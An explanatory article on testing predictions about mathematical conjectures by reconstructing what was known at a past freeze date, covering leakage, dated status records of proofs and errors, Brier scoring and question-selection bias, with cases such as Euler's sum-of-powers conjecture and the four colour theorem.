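# Reconstructing past states of mathematical knowledge to test predictions about conjectures

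## What the test asks and why mathematics is a special case

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as probably true without a proof. Some conjectures stay open for centuries, but mathematicians still form views about them, judging some almost certainly true and others uncertain. Nobody can check these views while a conjecture is open, but many old conjectures have since been resolved and can be used to test predictions. A tester gives a predictor (a mathematician, a formula or an AI model) only the information available before the conjecture was resolved, asks how likely it is to be true, and compares the answer with what mathematicians later established.

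Take a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's from 1778. Euler proposed that, for n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to sum to another nth power. So two cubes never make a cube, three fourth powers never make a fourth power, and four fifth powers never make a fifth power. Suppose the test stops the clock at 31 December 1965. By then the case of cubes had a proof. For fifth powers there was an example from 1934, $7^5+43^5+57^5+80^5+100^5=107^5$, which uses five terms and so sits exactly at Euler's limit. Nobody had published a counterexample. Then came a two-sentence note, dated 27 June 1966, in which Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported the result of a computer search:

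$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

That is four fifth powers, one fewer than Euler allowed.

A clean prediction would be a number, such as a probability of 0.6 that the conjecture is true, that someone reached using the number theory of 1965 and no information from the summer of 1966. It may well be inaccurate, since "clean" describes only the information used to produce it.

### Terms and scoring

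The *freeze date* T, here the last day of 1965, is the cutoff date for the information the predictor may use. *Retrodiction* means using information available at a past date to predict an outcome that the tester already knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which studies AI forecasts of world events, uses the word interchangeably with "backtesting". The *resolution* is the event that settles the conjecture: a proof, a refutation, or a proof of independence, meaning that stated axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A *status record* is a dated list of what happened to the conjecture and when each event became public and accepted. The *frozen corpus* is the set of documents the predictor may use, in the versions that existed at T.

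*Leakage* is any route by which information from after T affects the prediction. A misdated document can cause it, and so can the text used to train a language model. A model's *training cutoff* therefore matters, because its training data should contain nothing from after that date. *Logical leakage* can occur even without a misdated or later document, because the fact that the tester chose this question and can score it narrows the possible answers.

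Let y be 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The *Brier score* of a stated probability p is $(p-y)^2$, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster in 1965 gives Euler's conjecture a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The conjecture is false, so y is 0 and they score 0.81 and 0.36. Both did worse than someone who answers 0.5 to every question, who always scores 0.25.

The rule has the useful property that lying does not pay. If a forecaster's real degree of belief is q, the score they should expect from announcing p is

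$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when p equals q. The leftover term, $q(1-q)$, is the price of being unsure. It also means that a single conjecture says very little about a forecaster, because a sensible 0.6 will often end up on the wrong side. The test needs many conjectures, and then their mix matters. If 90 out of 100 are true, a forecaster who says 0.9 every time averages 0.09 without having looked at any of them. Paleka and colleagues warn about this in forecasting generally: the Brier score gives too much weight to performance on questions with a high base rate.

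### Why use old conjectures at all

The alternative to reconstructing the past is to collect forecasts on conjectures that are open now and wait. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for forecasting world events, and say that researchers resort to backtesting because waiting can take months or years. In mathematics the wait can be far longer. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, fitted historical waiting times between the statement of a conjecture and its proof, and could not reject a constant rate of 0.01 proofs per conjecture per year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, a given conjecture has about a 9.5% chance of being proved within a decade, so a tester who wants 50 proofs in ten years would have to register forecasts on more than 500 conjectures. Hisano and Sornette think the data are too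 few, and the growth in the number of mathematicians too strong, for a meaningful conclusion, but nothing in their estimate suggests that waiting is practical.

AI has shortened the wait for answers to some conjectures. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that language models resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. But most of those had probably received little attention, and their mathematical significance is uncertain. A test of judgement about conjectures that people cared about and worked on for decades still has to rely mostly on past cases, whose answers are now known.

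### The answer already follows from the axioms

So far this is the same test that people run on elections and share prices. Mathematics differs because a conjecture is already true or false at the freeze date. Nobody in 1965 could have worked out the vote count of 1968, but $27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$ was true then too, and anyone who multiplied out the right five numbers would have seen it. This makes it surprisingly hard to say what "known at T" means.

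A definition built for world events shows the trouble. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break the reasons that a language model gives for a forecast into single claims and date each one (they also build a system to reduce the leakage they find). Writing $K(t)$ for everything publicly known at time t, they date a claim c by

$$\tau(c)=\inf\{t : c\in K(t)\ \text{or}\ c\ \text{is derivable from}\ K(t)\}$$

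The date of a claim c is the earliest time at which the public knew c or could have derived it. Timeless truths get the date $-\infty$. A claim counts as leaked if its date falls after the freeze date.

Suppose a language model is asked about Euler's conjecture as of 1965 and answers "false", citing the 1966 equation from its training. Because the equation is a timeless truth, its date is $-\infty$, and by this definition nothing has leaked. The sentence "Lander and Parkin found a counterexample in 1966" would count as leaked, because it reports an event. The model can therefore state the counterexample and still pass, as long as it doesn't mention the discovery. This exemption does no harm in the tasks that Zhang and colleagues study, such as ranking stocks or predicting basketball salaries and court rulings, because arithmetic alone doesn't reveal outcomes like who won a lawsuit.

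Dropping the exemption for timeless truths would not fix this, because the words "or derivable" have the same effect. A set of statements is *closed under deduction* if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. If "known at T" is closed in this way, then every theorem provable from the axioms of 1965 was already known in 1965, and so was every refutation. All the information that the tester wants to keep from the predictor then counts as old, so nothing can count as a leak and the test is empty.

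Dropping "or derivable" as well would be too restrictive. A predictor in 1965 could then not use the fact that $144^5$ is 61,917,364,224 unless somebody had printed it, even if the predictor had done the multiplication.

### Knowledge at a date, with a budget

The test needs an intermediate set, $K_b(T)$, containing the statements that were recorded and accessible by T, plus those that can be derived from them within a stated computation budget b. This set ranges from the record alone when b is zero to the record's deductive closure when b is unlimited. For budgets in between, it is not closed under deduction, because ten steps that each fit within b can together exceed it. This definition is a proposal, and no published study seems to have applied it to historical conjectures.

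Whether a question counts as a prediction can depend on the budget, as Euler's conjecture shows. *Four Fifths = A Fifth* (Hayes, 2014) describes repeating the 1966 search on a laptop with a few lines of Python. The program tries every set of four whole numbers below 150, at most about 21 million sets, and finds the counterexample in about 30 seconds. In 1965 the same search by pencil, at a minute per set, could have taken 40 years without a break. But the machine that Lander and Parkin used, the CDC 6600, was already in service in 1965 and could do around a million operations a second. Even at a hundred operations per set, it would have finished the search in less than an hour. The question about fifth powers is therefore still a prediction if the tester allows only pencil and paper, but not if the tester allows a day on the best computer of 1965, because that budget puts the counterexample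 inside $K_b(T)$.

Seconds are a poor unit for such a budget. One of Hayes's readers suggested a small change in how the program looks up fifth powers, and the running time fell from 36 seconds to 8. Adamczewski set the budget in money instead, allowing the models 50 dollars per attempt, which was enough for 30% of the conjectures. At 200 dollars per attempt, the best model reached 44% on a random subset of 100. A dollar budget works well for 2026 but not for 1965, because the money buys a model trained on a great deal of later mathematics. The budget has to specify a procedure as well as an amount, and the procedure must not bring in results or methods from after T.

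A statement can be on record without the predictor having noticed it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and gave its chance of solving each. Eight of them already had solutions, but the model marked only three of these as solved and described the other five as open. Under the definition here, all eight answers were known at the date of the list. The study excluded all eight when it tested the model's confidence, and a historical test should likewise exclude any conjecture that turns out to have had an answer before T.

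### Uncertainty about what logic has already fixed

It is odd to assign a probability of 0.6 to a statement that logic already makes true or false. Uncertainty about such a statement is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer that runs a known program. If the program's output depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen, only looking at the coin will help. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, reasoning alone is enough.

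Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second case. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In standard logic, a true statement follows from any statement, including 1+1=2. A coherent reasoner in 1965 therefore had to be as sure that Euler was wrong as that 1+1=2. This is the deductive-closure problem again, now in the predictor's beliefs instead of the public record.

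Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thought alone, without new evidence. His example was chess, where a player's estimate of a position improves with analysis even though all the pieces are visible from the start. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed requiring coherence only relative to what a person has worked out, so that B must be at least as probable as A only once the person knows that A implies B. Under this rule, it was rational to be unsure about Euler's conjecture in 1965, but the rule doesn't determine what probability to assign it.

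Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that does produce numbers. They treat the probability of a sentence as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders bet against these prices while a slow deductive process proves theorems. The prices count as good if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. They prove that such prices come to reflect many patterns among mathematical statements before the deductive process can prove the statements one by one. For digits of π that would take too long to compute, for example, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

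This is the best argument that a forecast about a settled matter can be good or bad by some standard other than luck. It is no use for the historical test, though, because the guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit, and the paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Nobody can run it to find out what probability Euler's conjecture deserved in 1965, so the test has to score many forecasts against what happened instead.

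Whether a conjecture is true is a purely logical question, but whether someone will settle it by 1970 also depends on who works on it and with what machines, so it also involves ordinary uncertainty about the world. A forecaster can do well on one question and badly on the other.

### Recall, proof and judgement

A predictor can reach the right answer by remembering it, proving it, or judging it likely on incomplete evidence, and the score does not distinguish between these. A model trained on the 1966 note might give Euler's conjecture a probability of 0.01, for a Brier score of 0.0001. A model that was not trained on the note can get the same score by writing and running Hayes's program.

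People who evaluate AI proofs have already met part of this problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which evaluates language models on randomly sampled conjectures, includes an audit form. The auditor records whether a revision or later work has settled the conjecture and, if so, whether the submitted proof reproduces, invokes, differs from or is independent of the proof found there. This entry does not affect whether the submitted proof counts as correct. That is reasonable for a benchmark of proofs, since a proof can be valid even if the model remembered it. In retrodiction, a remembered answer is useless even if it is correct. A proof found within the budget is legitimate, but it measures skill at proving, so a tester interested in judgement should count it separately.

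Someone judging Euler's conjecture might have used a rough count. Near $N^5$, roughly one whole number in $5N^4$ is a fifth power. The number of ways to choose four whole numbers, the largest of them between N and 2N, grows like $N^4$. If sums of four fifth powers are themselves fifth powers about as often as random numbers of that size, the factors of $N^4$ cancel, and each doubling of N adds the same expected number of counterexamples. That number is well below one, so a counterexample with a sum as small as $144^5$ would still have been a surprise. But N can be doubled indefinitely, so the expected total grows without limit, which suggests that the conjecture is false.

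The counting argument is not a proof, and in 1965 there was good reason to distrust it. Applied to cubes, it implies that infinitely many pairs of cubes sum to a cube, but there are none. A careful forecaster would have had to decide how much weight to give at n=5 to a method that fails at n=3, and might have settled on a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. The argument uses nothing from after 1965. It is harder to be sure that the decision to include it is free of hindsight, because anyone who builds the case today already knows that it gives the right answer for fifth powers.

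## Dating a conjecture's statement, proof and acceptance

Euler's conjecture is unusually easy to date because the counterexample is one line of arithmetic, which anyone who read the 1966 note could check immediately. But a long proof can take years to check. Some wrong proofs have stood for a decade, and some correct ones have gone unread or disbelieved. When a conjecture has a history like this, the tester can't determine what was known at T from a single date of resolution, and needs a status record with a separate entry for each event.

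The record has eight kinds of entry. The first two are the conjecture's first statement, in the original words, and any later changes to it. The next three are partial results, claimed proofs and refutations (right or wrong), and the errors people found in those claims. The last three are the resolution, its publication in a journal or book, and its acceptance, meaning the point at which specialists generally treated the matter as settled. The predictor should never see which claimed proof the tester has labelled as the resolution, because that label depends on hindsight.

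Even the year a problem was first stated can be hard to find. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 12,151 records of open research problems, nearly all mathematical, but found that year for only 28% of them. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, extracted 717 records of named open problems from recent papers whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI, and had no year for 388 of the records.

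### Two dates for every event

Database designers usually handle late information by storing two dates with each fact: the *valid time*, when the fact holds in the world, and the *transaction time*, when the database recorded it. Suppose an employee's pay rises on 1 June, but the office doesn't enter the rise until 15 June. The payroll run of 10 June uses the old figure. If the office later overwrites that figure, an auditor in July sees an underpayment and no reason for it. If the database keeps the old figure and both dates, the auditor can look up what it held on 10 June and see that the payroll clerk correctly used the figure on record.

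For a conjecture, the two dates are when an event happened and when the relevant community could know of it. "Could know" refers to access and not to attention. A preprint that nobody reads is still knowable from the day it goes online, while a proof in a drawer is not knowable at all. If $k_i$ is the date on which event i became knowable, a predictor frozen at T may see

$$R(T)=\{i : k_i\le T\}$$

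and nothing else from the record.

One date is not enough for a mistake in a published proof, because the mistake exists from publication but may not be found for years. If the tester dates it to publication, a predictor frozen soon afterwards is given information that was not yet known. If the tester dates it only to its discovery, the conjecture is recorded as proved in the meantime, and the tester may wrongly discard it although it was still open.

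Which questions are worth asking depends on two dates in the record, the date c when a sound resolution first became public and the date a when specialists accepted it. If T is before c, the tester can ask whether the conjecture is true. If T falls between c and a, that question no longer tests foresight, because a predictor could find the answer by reading what is already public. The tester can still ask whether the claimed proof is sound, or whether specialists will accept it by a stated date. In every case, the outcome y is based on what mathematicians know today, not what they believed at T.

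Like the computation budget, this method is a proposal. The closest existing work is by Yao and colleagues, who record dates and evidence for 110 problems resolved in 2026.

### A wrong proof that stood for eleven years

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof. Kempe's method removes a region with at most five neighbours, colours the rest of the map, and then puts the region back. If the neighbours already use all four colours, the method frees one by swapping two colours along a chain of regions. A region with five neighbours may need two swaps, and Kempe assumed that each would work regardless of the other. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the two swaps interfere with each other. Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but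 not the conjecture.

| Entry | Happened | Could be known |
|---|---|---|
| First statement, by Francis Guthrie | 1852 | 1854, from a letter in a London magazine |
| Claimed proof, by Kempe | 1879 | 1879 |
| Other claimed proofs, by Peter Guthrie Tait | 1880 | 1880 |
| Error in Kempe's proof | 1879 | 1890 |
| Partial result, by Heawood: five colours are enough | 1890 | 1890 |
| Error in Tait's proofs | 1880 | 1891 |
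| Resolution, by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken | 1976 | 1976 |
| Full publication | 1977 | 1977 |
| Acceptance | gradual, because the proof relied on a computer | from 1977 |

If the freeze date is the end of 1885, the predictor should be told that Kempe had published a proof, that Tait had offered others, and that nobody had objected in print. It should also have the text of the proofs, since a careful reader in 1885 could have found the mistake.

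It is fair to ask forecasters whether the four colour conjecture is true, because no sound proof existed until 1976, but the scores can reward misplaced trust in Kempe's flawed proof. A forecaster who trusts Kempe and says 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.0001, while one who notices the weak step and says 0.8 gets 0.04, which is worse. The tester should therefore ask separately whether Kempe's proof is valid. It is not, so the outcome is 0, and an answer of 0.99 scores 0.98 while a sceptical 0.3 scores 0.09. The tester should report the two scores separately. Asking whether a proof is valid can itself arouse suspicion, so the tester must also ask this about proofs from the period that held up.

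### Sound proofs that few people believed or read

The class number one problem concerns number systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number, −d, to the fractions. In some of these systems, the whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Mathematicians knew nine such systems, the largest with d = 163, and conjectured that there were no others. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher and radio engineer, published a proof in the well-known journal *Mathematische Zeitschrift*. Specialists thought it had a serious gap because it relied on results in an older textbook that they considered unproved. Heegner died in 1965, and Alan Baker and Harold Stark settled the problem independently in 1966 and 1967. Stark and others then reexamined Heegner's paper and found that the argument was essentially right and the gap minor.

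A predictor frozen in 1960 should be given Heegner's 1952 paper, but it should be given the doubts about the paper only if the tester can find a letter or review that had recorded them by then. Much of the scepticism seems to have spread by conversation, and a historian's later remark that "nobody believed it" is not evidence available in 1960. The tester should not score the question of whether a tenth system exists, because a sound proof had been in print for eight years. Someone could object that a proof with a gap is not yet a proof, which would move the resolution to 1966. For that question, it is therefore safer to freeze before 1952 than between 1952 and 1966. A better question for a 1960 freeze is whether Heegner's argument can be repaired without a new idea, which it can.

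Thomas Royen's case is one of neglect more than disbelief. The Gaussian correlation inequality concerns two shapes A and B that are convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points) and symmetric about a common centre. If μ is a bell-curve probability distribution with the same centre, the inequality states that

$$\mu(A\cap B)\ge\mu(A)\,\mu(B)$$

The Gaussian correlation inequality implies that if a player's darts scatter in a bell curve around the bullseye, hitting one of two convex shapes symmetric about the bullseye never makes hitting the other less likely. Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, posted a short proof online in August 2014 and published it in a journal that few specialists followed. Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak circulated an exposition in December 2015, but most mathematicians probably heard of the proof only in 2017, after a magazine article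 about it.

The proof became knowable in August 2014. A tester who dates it by when it became well known would enter 2017 and wrongly treat a freeze date of June 2015 as safe. A predictor with access to everything online in June 2015 could find the paper. With that freeze date, the tester should let the predictor see the paper without telling it that the proof is correct, and score its judgement of the proof (y is 1). To test predictions about whether the inequality holds, the tester should use a freeze date before August 2014.

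### A proof under examination

Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending. Grigori Perelman proved that it must, as part of a proof of a much broader conjecture, in three preprints he posted between November 2002 and July 2003. The preprints were terse, and several teams spent years working out the details.

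| Entry | Class number one | Gaussian correlation | Poincaré conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1801, by Gauss in an older language | 1972, in general form | 1904 |
| Partial or related results | 1934: at most one system missing | 1977: two dimensions | 1961 and 1982: higher-dimensional versions |
| Sound proof public | 1952 | August 2014 | November 2002 to July 2003 |
| Errors | suspected gap, cleared by 1969 | none | gaps in detail, filled by 2006 |
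| Publication | 1952 | 2014 | none by Perelman; full accounts by others from 2006 |
| Acceptance | 1966–67 for the result, about 1969 for Heegner's proof | 2015 to 2017 | 2006 |

A predictor whose knowledge stops at the end of 2004 should have Perelman's preprints and the notes that other mathematicians had made public by then. It should also know that experts were still checking the proof and had reported no fatal error. The tester should again not score predictions on whether the Poincaré conjecture is true, but can score them on whether the proof was accepted, provided that the tester defines acceptance precisely. By the end of 2006, three teams had written out full accounts of the proof, and the International Mathematical Union had awarded Perelman a Fields Medal, which he declined. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a million dollars for a solution, did not award its prize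 until 2010. If a forecaster gave a probability of 0.8 that specialists would accept the proof by the end of 2006, the squared error is 0.04 if acceptance means the medal and 0.64 if it means the prize.

### How often "open" is wrong

Historians have studied these four cases closely. Most conjectures get less attention, and one may still be listed as open long after somebody has published the answer. A test needs many conjectures, and there aren't enough famous ones, so it must also use less-studied ones.

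The best evidence that published solutions can go unnoticed comes from Thomas Bloom's website, which catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, as they report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved over the next few months, mostly by finding old solutions. That count can't be used to calculate the site's error rate, because it comes from a community wiki that *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes as an observational record of varied activity.

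In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI research agent on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open, and reported the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). The agent flagged 212 of its answers as potentially correct, and human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The other 13 correctly answered the problem as he meant it.

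At first Feng and colleagues counted five of the 13 as new and eight as already in the literature. Days after they posted the paper, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that one of the five used a construction that he had published in a comment on another problem's page. They reclassified it, which makes four new and nine old:

| Erdős problem | Posed | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 1980 | 1977, a consequence of a theorem by Erdős and Donald Newman |
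| 397 | 1980 | 2012, in a Chinese olympiad selection test |
| 591 | 1982 | recorded in a 1999 paper; a stronger result in 2010 |
| 659 | 1997 | 2014, in a blog post that left one case out |
| 705 | 1981 | 1999, in a doctoral thesis |
| 935 (one of three questions) | 1976 | November 2025, in van Doorn's comment |
| 992 | 1964 | 1994, in a journal article |
| 1089 | 1975 | 1981, in a remark |
| 1105 | 1975 | cycles in 2005; paths in an unpublished 2021 manuscript |

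Five of the nine answers had been available for at least 25 years. A conjecture that was settled before it was posed has no usable freeze date. Erdős asked problem 333 three years after helping to prove the theorem that answers it. Feng and colleagues mention another such case, problem 707, which Erdős posed decades after Marshall Hall published an example in 1947 that refutes it.

At least nine of the 700 labels (1.3%) were wrong. Feng and colleagues looked for earlier solutions only where the agent had produced a good answer, so they would have missed old solutions to the other problems. They also think it highly plausible that people had found the apparently new solutions years ago and never published them. Solutions to obscure Erdős problems like these are seldom worth sending to a journal, as Scientific American explains, and later papers seldom cite them. The mathematicians who made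 the 1981 remark seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős.

The audit in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* gives a higher rate for the 100 geometric conjectures that ChatGPT had listed. Eight already had answers by the forecast date of 12 August 2026. The model had solved two while compiling the list, and outside work had settled the other six. The model had wrongly listed five conjectures as open, about 5% of the 97 with that label. This rate may also be too low, because the study does not show that it carried out the uniform, dated literature searches that an appendix says are needed to exclude rediscovery. Outside mathematicians settled three more conjectures after the forecast date. Those rightly stayed in the analysis because their answers were not public when the model gave its probabilities.

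The scorers had no usable true-or-false target for another five of the 100. Three were not clear true-or-false statements. The other two omitted a condition from the original source, and the model answered the defective version. One of these concerned an equation with a parameter a and accidentally allowed a = 0, which makes the equation hold for every function. The model's counterexample was correct for that version but did not refute the intended conjecture.

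Neither rate applies directly to conjectures from 1900 or 1950, because Erdős's problems are often minor and ChatGPT had chosen conjectures it rated itself likely to solve. But a tester who takes 500 lesser-known conjectures from old lists should expect between several and a few dozen to have been answered before the freeze date.

### Rules for disputed and obscure resolutions

1. Date a resolution from the earliest public version that settles the conjecture exactly as posed, and write down the basis for the date. Yao and colleagues do this with preprints, dated posts, editions of problem lists and similar evidence. A later journal version, simplification or computer-checked proof does not move the date. If the evidence gives only a range, freeze before the range begins.

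2. Count an obscure answer from the day that someone could have read it, even if its author didn't know what it answered. Personal web pages count if an archive kept a dated copy. When the mathematician Martin Hairer contributed a supposedly unpublished problem to an AI challenge in 2026, contestants found a partial proof in an archived copy of Hairer's own website. Private letters and drafts don't count until someone makes them public.

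3. Search equally hard for earlier answers to every question, and finish before scoring. If the tester searches only when a predictor does surprisingly well, the exclusions will fall mainly on its successes.

4. Treat a claimed resolution as a claim until someone other than its author has checked it or a proof checker has accepted it. Jin and colleagues label 510 of their 717 records as resolved, but they take the label from the authors' own descriptions and do not check the mathematics. Yao and colleagues grade the evidence instead. For 85 of their 110 resolved problems they recomputed a finite certificate, such as a counterexample, or ran a complete proof through a proof checker. For 21 they relied on outside corroboration, and four were still awaiting verification. Grades can change too: when they reviewed an earlier version of the collection, they removed one problem because its answer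 was already in the literature and another because the claimed solution was wrong.

5. If specialists still disagree today about whether a proof is sound, leave the conjecture's truth unscored, because there is no agreed y. A question about acceptance by a fixed date can stay if the tester defined acceptance beforehand.

6. Publish the results with and without the doubtful cases. In the study of ChatGPT's 100 conjectures, the share solved fell from 13% to 10% after the exclusions, but the Brier score hardly changed, from 0.346 to 0.351.

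## Choosing questions without revealing their answers

With a good status record, a tester can pick conjectures that were open at T, but the choice of questions can still reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and illustrate it with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller asks only questions whose answers are already known in 2035, the answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040.

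Ordinary questions can have the same flaw. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could know the answer only if she had died. A dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. All the dataset's questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, when only "yes" could have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

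The same thing happens if a tester in 2026 asks whether anyone will settle a certain conjecture before 2050. The tester can score the question only if someone already has. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could check every possible answer at the time of scoring. For a question with a deadline, this means the deadline must have passed.

The question "Is this conjecture true?" has no deadline, and the tester can score it only if someone has proved or refuted the conjecture. Some collections of problems allow only one of these outcomes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes two collections of open problems that ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a computer can check. If no such object exists, no submission can show this, and the makers of one collection estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable. In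 a historical test built from the solved problems in such a collection, the answer would always be that the object exists. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this by accepting a formal proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

### Questions written with the answer in hand

A question can also be so specific that only someone who knew the outcome would have thought to ask it. Some researchers generate forecasting questions from news articles. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions like this without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, forecasting sites where people write the questions in advance, it got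 only 55% and 59% right.

Euler's conjecture shows how this could happen in mathematics. A tester who knows the 1966 counterexample will be tempted to ask only about fifth powers, and a predictor may well wonder why the question covers only those. Asking separately about every power from the fourth to the tenth, including any that are still open today, would be safer. In general, the tester should take the question from a document written before T, not from the paper that settled it.

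### What the selection alone gives away

Even a well-worded question can reveal information about its answer if the tester includes only conjectures that someone has since settled, because true and false conjectures may be settled at different speeds. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to calculate the size of the effect.

Suppose that 1,000 conjectures are open at T, of which 800 are true and 200 false. Mathematicians prove the true ones at a rate of 1% a year and refute the false ones at 3% a year. These are *constant hazards*, meaning that a conjecture's chance of being settled in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has been open. After t years, a fraction $1-e^{-0.01t}$ of the true conjectures have proofs and a fraction $1-e^{-0.03t}$ of the false ones have refutations, so

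$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{settled by }t)=\frac{0.8\,(1-e^{-0.01t})}{0.8\,(1-e^{-0.01t})+0.2\,(1-e^{-0.03t})}$$

For 40 years, this is 0.264/(0.264+0.140), or about 65%. For 5 years, it is 0.0390/(0.0390+0.0279), or about 58%.

| Years after T | Proved | Refuted | Still open | True among the settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 28 | 933 | 58% |
| 40 | 264 | 140 | 596 | 65% |

A predictor can exploit this without doing any mathematics. If it knows the rates and that the tester kept only conjectures settled within 40 years, it can answer 0.65 every time, for an average Brier score of 0.226. A forecaster who correctly believes that 80% of the conjectures open at T are true and always answers 0.8 scores 0.248. If the tester keeps only conjectures settled within five years, the same two strategies score 0.243 and 0.290. The second score is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, even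 though 80% is the right base rate for conjectures open at T.

Knowing when a conjecture was settled helps even more. Among conjectures settled t years after T, the share that are true is $1/(1+0.75e^{-0.02t})$, which is 57% at the start, 75% after 40 years and 91% after 100. A tester who sets each question's deadline shortly after the conjecture was settled therefore reveals part of the answer.

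A predictor that doesn't know it is being tested can't use any of this, but the selection still distorts its score. The tester should compare every predictor with a baseline that accounts for how the questions were selected, here one that always answers 0.65. It also helps to report how often a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true conjecture than to a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A predictor that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, whatever the mix of true and false conjectures. Selection doesn't change the expected result on this measure if it depends only on whether a conjecture is true.

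The real rates are unknown. Hisano and Sornette estimated how long conjectures take to be resolved, but they pooled proofs with refutations. False conjectures might be settled faster because a single counterexample is enough, but a conjecture whose smallest counterexample is enormous can remain open for a very long time.

### Keeping the conjectures that stayed open

The obvious fix is to use every conjecture on a list that was open at T, including those still unsettled. Statisticians call the unsettled cases *censored*, because the tester knows that the resolution takes longer than the period observed, but not how much longer or what it will be.

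Estimates of waiting times need to include censored cases. In the invented example, the 404 conjectures settled within 40 years took about 18 years on average, although the average wait is 100 years for a true conjecture and 33 for a false one. In 2010, New Scientist used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, by 2024. A reader objected that the method considered only solved problems. Hisano and Sornette therefore used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 84 of them still open, and got 41% after allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians. Nobody had settled the problem by the end of 2024, which is only weak evidence against either estimate.

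Censored cases are less useful for predictions about truth, because they have no y to score against. Without assumptions about the 596 open conjectures, the tester knows only that between 264 and 860 of the 1,000 are true. The invented rates imply that about 90% of the open ones are true, but a real tester would have to estimate these rates. If the hazards were constant, the tester could estimate both rates from how much faster refutations decline than proofs. But real hazards may not be constant, so the tester should report how much the scores change under different assumptions about the open cases.

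Adding open conjectures from a different source can create a new leak, because a problem's source may then hint at whether it has been solved. Yao and colleagues combined their 110 resolved problems with 90 that were still open. Of the 63 problems from Wikipedia or Formal Conjectures, a library of formally stated conjectures, 50 are open. Of the 68 from the Erdős website, 40 are solved, as are 57 of the remaining 69. Someone who knew only each problem's source could guess the more common status for that source and be right about 147 of the 200, or 74%. Someone who always guessed "solved" would be right about 110. This doesn't matter for their benchmark, which tests whether AI can find proofs, but it would spoil a test of forecasts about which problems get solved.

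### Asking what will have happened by a given year

The tester can also ask what a conjecture's status will be at the end of year Y: proved, refuted, shown to be independent of the standard axioms, or still open. Once Y has passed, the tester can check any of these answers, so every conjecture on the list gets a score. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, shows why independence needs its own category. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. The correct answer is therefore "still open" for 1950 and "independent" for 1970.

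With several possible answers, the Brier score becomes $\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability given to answer k and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 to 2. In the invented example, a forecaster who knows only the base rates would predict 26% proved, 14% refuted and 60% open after 40 years, for an average score of about 0.56. After five years the average is about 0.13, because 93% of the conjectures are still open, which makes the outcomes easy to predict. The tester therefore learns more from long deadlines, and Y should be the same number of years after T for every conjecture.

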